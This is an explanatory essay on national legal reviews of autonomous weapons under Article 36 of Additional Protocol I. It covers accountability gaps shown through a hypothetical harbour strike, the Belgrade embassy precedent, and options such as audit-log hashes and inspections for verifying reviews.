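Many parties do not seem to comply either. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. If that figure includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties, then at most 17 of the 175 parties were known to conduct reviews, or about one in ten. Other states may review weapons in secret, and the count is a poor guide to how many of the world's weapons are reviewed, because some of the largest arms producers do conduct reviews. But countries that only buy weapons are also required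 to review them.

A Ukrainian delegate told the Group of Governmental Experts in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine called reviews an "emerging standard" of international law and wanted the Group's text to strengthen it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had told the Group in March that reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36. That is true for parties to the Protocol, but a new treaty could extend the obligation to states outside it, such as Pakistan, which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons.

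States that publish anything about their weapons reviews usually publish their procedures and not their conclusions. SIPRI (2017) compiled the procedures of nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, including Britain and Germany. Australia published a guide in 2024. These documents can show who conducts a review and what the reviewers consider, but not whether they ever reject a weapon.

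### A strike that nobody intended

Suppose the munition's search area included a harbour with a ship-tracking radar. Years earlier, an analyst at the manufacturer had added this type of radar to the library of military signals because a supplier had mislabelled a recording. Testers never tried the munition against that type of radar. Lawyers approved the munition only for open terrain, but the manual left out that condition. The commander read a summary that reported no errors in 300 trials and launched the munition, which destroyed the radar and killed six port workers.

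*State responsibility.* A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, whatever individual soldiers intended. This rule dates from at least 1907 and also binds states outside Additional Protocol I. But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule of international law. It could argue that the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest, reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake violates the law. If the state is a party to the Protocol, the other side could argue that a defective review was itself a breach. Against a state outside the Protocol, the other side would need a less settled argument, such as Buchan's reading of the Geneva Conventions. It might also have no court to hear its claim.

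Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This does not fit the harbour strike well, because a munition cannot commit a crime and the analyst does not work for the commander. The commander could be liable for launching the attack, but the main war crimes involving attacks on civilians require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A commander who had seen the words "open terrain only" and launched over a harbour anyway would be much easier to prosecute, as would superiors who kept using the munition after learning of the first mistake.

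*The developer's position.* The analyst is a civilian who made a clerical error in peacetime. Prosecutors could not easily treat the analyst as an accomplice, since that normally requires someone else to have committed a crime. The families could sue the manufacturer, but such claims may fail. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies involved in making the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims because they arose from combat.

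The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) to oppose autonomous weapons. He thought it would be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for a choice that neither could control, and meaningless to punish the machine. According to the United Nations transcript, Mozambique's delegate raised the same worry in September 2026, saying that increased autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility.

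Governments that rely on existing law can reply that it already binds someone at every step. Lawyers must review the munition properly, the commander must take precautions, and the state must answer for both. The armed forces can discipline careless officers without proving a war crime. Ukraine made a narrower version of this argument when it told the Group that a separate provision on accountability for development and acquisition was unnecessary, because the paragraph on reviews already reflected those obligations.

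They can also point out that the problem is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should face charges, because other officials had given them the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to the embassy and compensated the victims separately.

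The Belgrade case suggests a gap in individual criminal responsibility, but not necessarily in state responsibility. Autonomous weapons would probably widen that gap, because more of the important mistakes would happen years before an attack and outside the armed forces. A treaty could help without creating a new crime, for example by requiring states to compensate civilians harmed by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault.

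### What outsiders could check

When states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The idea did not win wide support, so each state reviews its own weapons. Other parties can ask a government about its review procedures, according to the ICRC commentary on the Protocol, but Article 36 gives them no way to check the government's conclusions.

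Publishing policies is the easiest measure to introduce. Outsiders could then check whether a state's policy requires a new review after an update and whether it covers software like Maven, but not whether officials follow it.

States could reveal more by sharing their review methods. In 2015, lawyers and officials from fourteen states compared their practices at a forum described in the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). France proposed in 2020 that states exchange information on their procedures and jointly define best practices. Britain told the Group in September 2026 that encouraging such voluntary exchanges was the most valuable part of the draft paragraph on reviews. Such exchanges probably help governments that want to improve, but because they are voluntary, unwilling governments can stay away.

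Audit logs would give investigators evidence about a particular weapon. British diplomats told the Group that engineers call a system "traceable" if they can reconstruct its life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. In the harbour case, such a record could lead investigators to the mislabelled recording. Britain still wanted the text to refer only to explainability, and the Group later dropped both terms.

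A state could make its logs more credible without publishing them. When it fields the weapon, it could give other governments a cryptographic hash of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. If the state later showed investigators the log, they could confirm that nobody had changed it since. The hash would not prove that the original entries were true. The munition would also have to record which version of its software it was running, or investigators might examine the wrong log.

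Visitors from other governments could interview reviewers, watch tests and examine equipment. They could confirm that a munition has an abort link and see whether it works under jamming. They would find it much harder to confirm that the munition they saw runs the same software as those in the warehouse, or that technicians will not change that software the next day.

Experience with verifying other weapons treaties is not very encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one party demand a short-notice inspection of another, but nobody had used this power by 2021, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it. Goussac and Liivoja note that states have not agreed on any verification regime for military AI. The Group's parties have not even decided whether their new instrument should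 be binding.

### The secrecy objection

Governments have a legitimate reason to keep many reviews secret. A full review of the munition would describe its signal library, its test failures and the conditions in which it works badly. An enemy could use that information to hide its radars or to trick the munition into striking civilians. Türkiye takes a related position, refusing to accept any duty to share source code or training data.

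Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a rigorous review from a superficial one. Buchan reports that it has led to scepticism about whether some states conduct reviews at all.

Most counter-proposals do not ask for the secret information. Goussac and Liivoja want states to be open about how they review AI even if they cannot reveal the results. The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the provision, wants governments to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. Information about harm should be easier to release than test data, since people in the area already know that a strike happened. States could also publish a yearly count of the weapons they reviewed, restricted and rejected, without naming them.

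These proposals would not reveal whether lawyers had approved a particular munition on good evidence. A few security-cleared inspectors from allied countries could find out by reading the whole file. Rivals would have little reason to trust the inspectors' verdict, but at least someone outside the government would have checked.

### What evidence would show that national measures are enough

A yearly count would be a useful start, but a low number of rejections could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that engineers consult lawyers early and abandon bad designs before the formal review. Counts of the weapons that reviewers restricted and the updates they sent back for more tests would be more informative.

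Governments could also test how well national reviews work. Organisers could write a realistic file on a fictional munition with ten faults, such as a civilian radar in the target library, trials that all used the same few models, and an untested update. Teams from different countries would review the file separately. If almost every team found at least eight faults and set similar limits on use, the case for relying on national reviews would be much stronger. If some teams found nine and others two, the result would suggest that civilians' safety depends heavily on which country reviews a weapon.

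The exercise would need to include India, Pakistan and Türkiye as well as the countries that already publish their procedures. Even good results would show only what reviewers can do with time and a complete file. Evidence from real incidents would still be needed to show that states follow the reviewers' conditions in war, find the cause when a weapon hits the wrong target, and fix it before using the weapon again.

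Secrecy is a weak reason to refuse the exercise, because the munition would be fictional.
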